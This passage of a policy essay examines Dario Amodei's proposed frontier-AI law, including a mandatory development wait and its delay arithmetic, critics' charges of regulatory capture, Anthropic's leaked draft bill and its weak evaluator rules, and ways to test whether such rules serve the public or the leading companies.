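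On 30 November, Amodei followed this with an outline for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes its most novel part as a legal wait before a significantly more capable model can help to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days. The delay to the next model would be shorter than the wait, because developers could continue working with their older models. If the new model makes research s times as fast and the wait lasts W days, the delay is

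W × (1 − 1/s)

as long as the remaining work takes longer than the wait. A model that doubles the speed of research would cause a delay of 30 to 45 days. If it made research ten times as fast, the delay would be 54 to 81 days. The rule would therefore slow development most when AI was doing most of the work, which is when Gan's model places most of the danger.

Anthropic has set itself a 14-day period during which its staff can use a new model for safety and security work but not for research that makes future models more capable. This puts safety work first, though two weeks is short. The company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could reverse them.

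The proposed law would also require companies to assess risks when they start training a model or using it internally. A government agency could stop a training run as well as a release. Amodei had considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capability research, but now prefers to block models that reach a certain capability without matching safeguards. In a second article, Parekh points out that the second approach is better for Nvidia, because a limit on computing power would directly reduce demand for chips. It also suits Anthropic, which has already committed to buying many chips.

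On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes, which companies would raise only as safeguards proved effective. They did not say who would enforce the limits. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body. Engineers can revise a technical standard more easily than a legislature can amend a law, but Europe's standards bodies missed their deadlines for the AI Act. The leading developers also employ many of the engineers a new body would need.

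### Who profits from a slower race

The companies asking for limits could profit from them. Suppose a model costs $6 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month until a better one replaces it. If it is replaced after eight months, the developer makes $2 billion. If limits slow progress and it is replaced after ten months, the profit doubles to $4 billion. Customers wait two months longer for a better model, and a newcomer with no model to sell gains nothing from the delay.

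Sacks responded to the September essay by telling Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, but not to ask for anything in return. According to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026), he rejected an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed an approval process that would replace product liability, and questioned METR's independence. He called the November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

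The worry about a cartel is reasonable, because companies that meet to agree on speed could also agree on prices. A law with public limits would reduce that danger, since the companies wouldn't need a private agreement. Sacks's alternatives are weaker. In the race models, a company that slows down alone gives up much of its chance of winning. Liability can't make a company pay more than it owns, and Amodei says companies that comply with his proposed law should still be liable for harm.

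The political communication scholar Dave Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company is currently winning the race and was not worried enough to delay selling its shares. He also doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn far less, they may hope for a job at the company they are checking, and if they earn as much, the money will probably come from the industry. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at Enron.

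Karpf is right that bank supervisors have influence because the law backs them. But he goes too far in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The September essay already asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the November essay warns against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves.

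The technology analyst Ben Thompson also accepts that the motive is concern about safety. But in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026), he argues that rapid improvement in models has created business problems for the leading developers, which a slower pace would ease. One problem involves the software that turns a model into a working agent. Thompson had expected Anthropic and OpenAI to earn high profits by building the model and this software together, but Microsoft now has its own agent software that can switch between different companies' models, including downloadable ones. If customers can replace a model that easily, a developer may welcome more time to give them reasons to stay.

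Amodei's defenders can reply that the new duties would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Start-ups would be exempt, while Anthropic would have to wait up to 90 days before releasing each major new model. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a wait that bound only the leader could erase most of its lead. If the wait also bound its closest rivals, the leader would be much more likely to stay in front. Who gains therefore depends largely on which companies count as near the frontier.

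Amodei also says that Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for two months, and six weeks of postponed training is a real setback in such a close race. But its shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading after the November announcement. Investors apparently didn't expect the plan to hurt the company much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

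A rule can benefit the leading companies without harming the public. In Gan's model, the shared speed limit that is best for the companies as a group also makes a catastrophe much less likely. The important questions are whether a rule makes people safer and whether another rule could do so while benefiting the leaders less.

### How to tell capture from public benefit

Exemptions are the easiest part of a law to check. A law that protects established companies would exempt their existing models or hold a start-up with ten employees to the same rules. Amodei's outline does neither openly, but it would still be worrying if the final text exempted the leaders' current models or covered small companies that only adapt a downloadable model.

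Control over the tests matters at least as much, and here Anthropic's record is less reassuring. In June, Amodei wanted either a government agency or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill Anthropic had been showing members of Congress. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*), and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*). Such evaluators would have good reason to compete by charging less and testing less strictly.

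The draft would also have made dangerous models hard to stop. To block one, the government would have had to convince a court that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The court would have had to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also have overridden the laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois, which Anthropic had supported.

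After safety advocates protested, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. He said the draft turned earlier proposals into legal language and left out some of what the company wanted. Six weeks later, in his November outline, Amodei asked for licensed evaluators and a federal law that lets states go further in most areas.

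The draft could reflect fear of the government as much as a wish to hold back rivals. In June, officials had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models with little explanation, so the company had reason to want a court involved. Either way, the private draft was considerably more favorable to Anthropic than its public essays were, and legislative text is better evidence of what a company wants than an essay by its chief executive. The draft improved only after outsiders had read it.

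Once a law is in force, researchers could count how many new companies come close to the frontier each year and compare this with places that have no such law. A low count would prove little without the comparison, because few companies can afford to compete at the frontier anyway. Researchers could also track prices and serious incidents. If entry falls and prices rise while serious incidents remain as common as before, the law is mainly benefiting the leading companies. If incidents become rarer, the public may be getting something worth the higher prices.

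OpenAI's president and Anthropic have given money to opposite sides of the political debate over AI regulation. If strict rules mainly protected leading companies from newcomers, all the leaders should want them. Either one of the two has misjudged its commercial interests, or those interests don't fully explain their positions.
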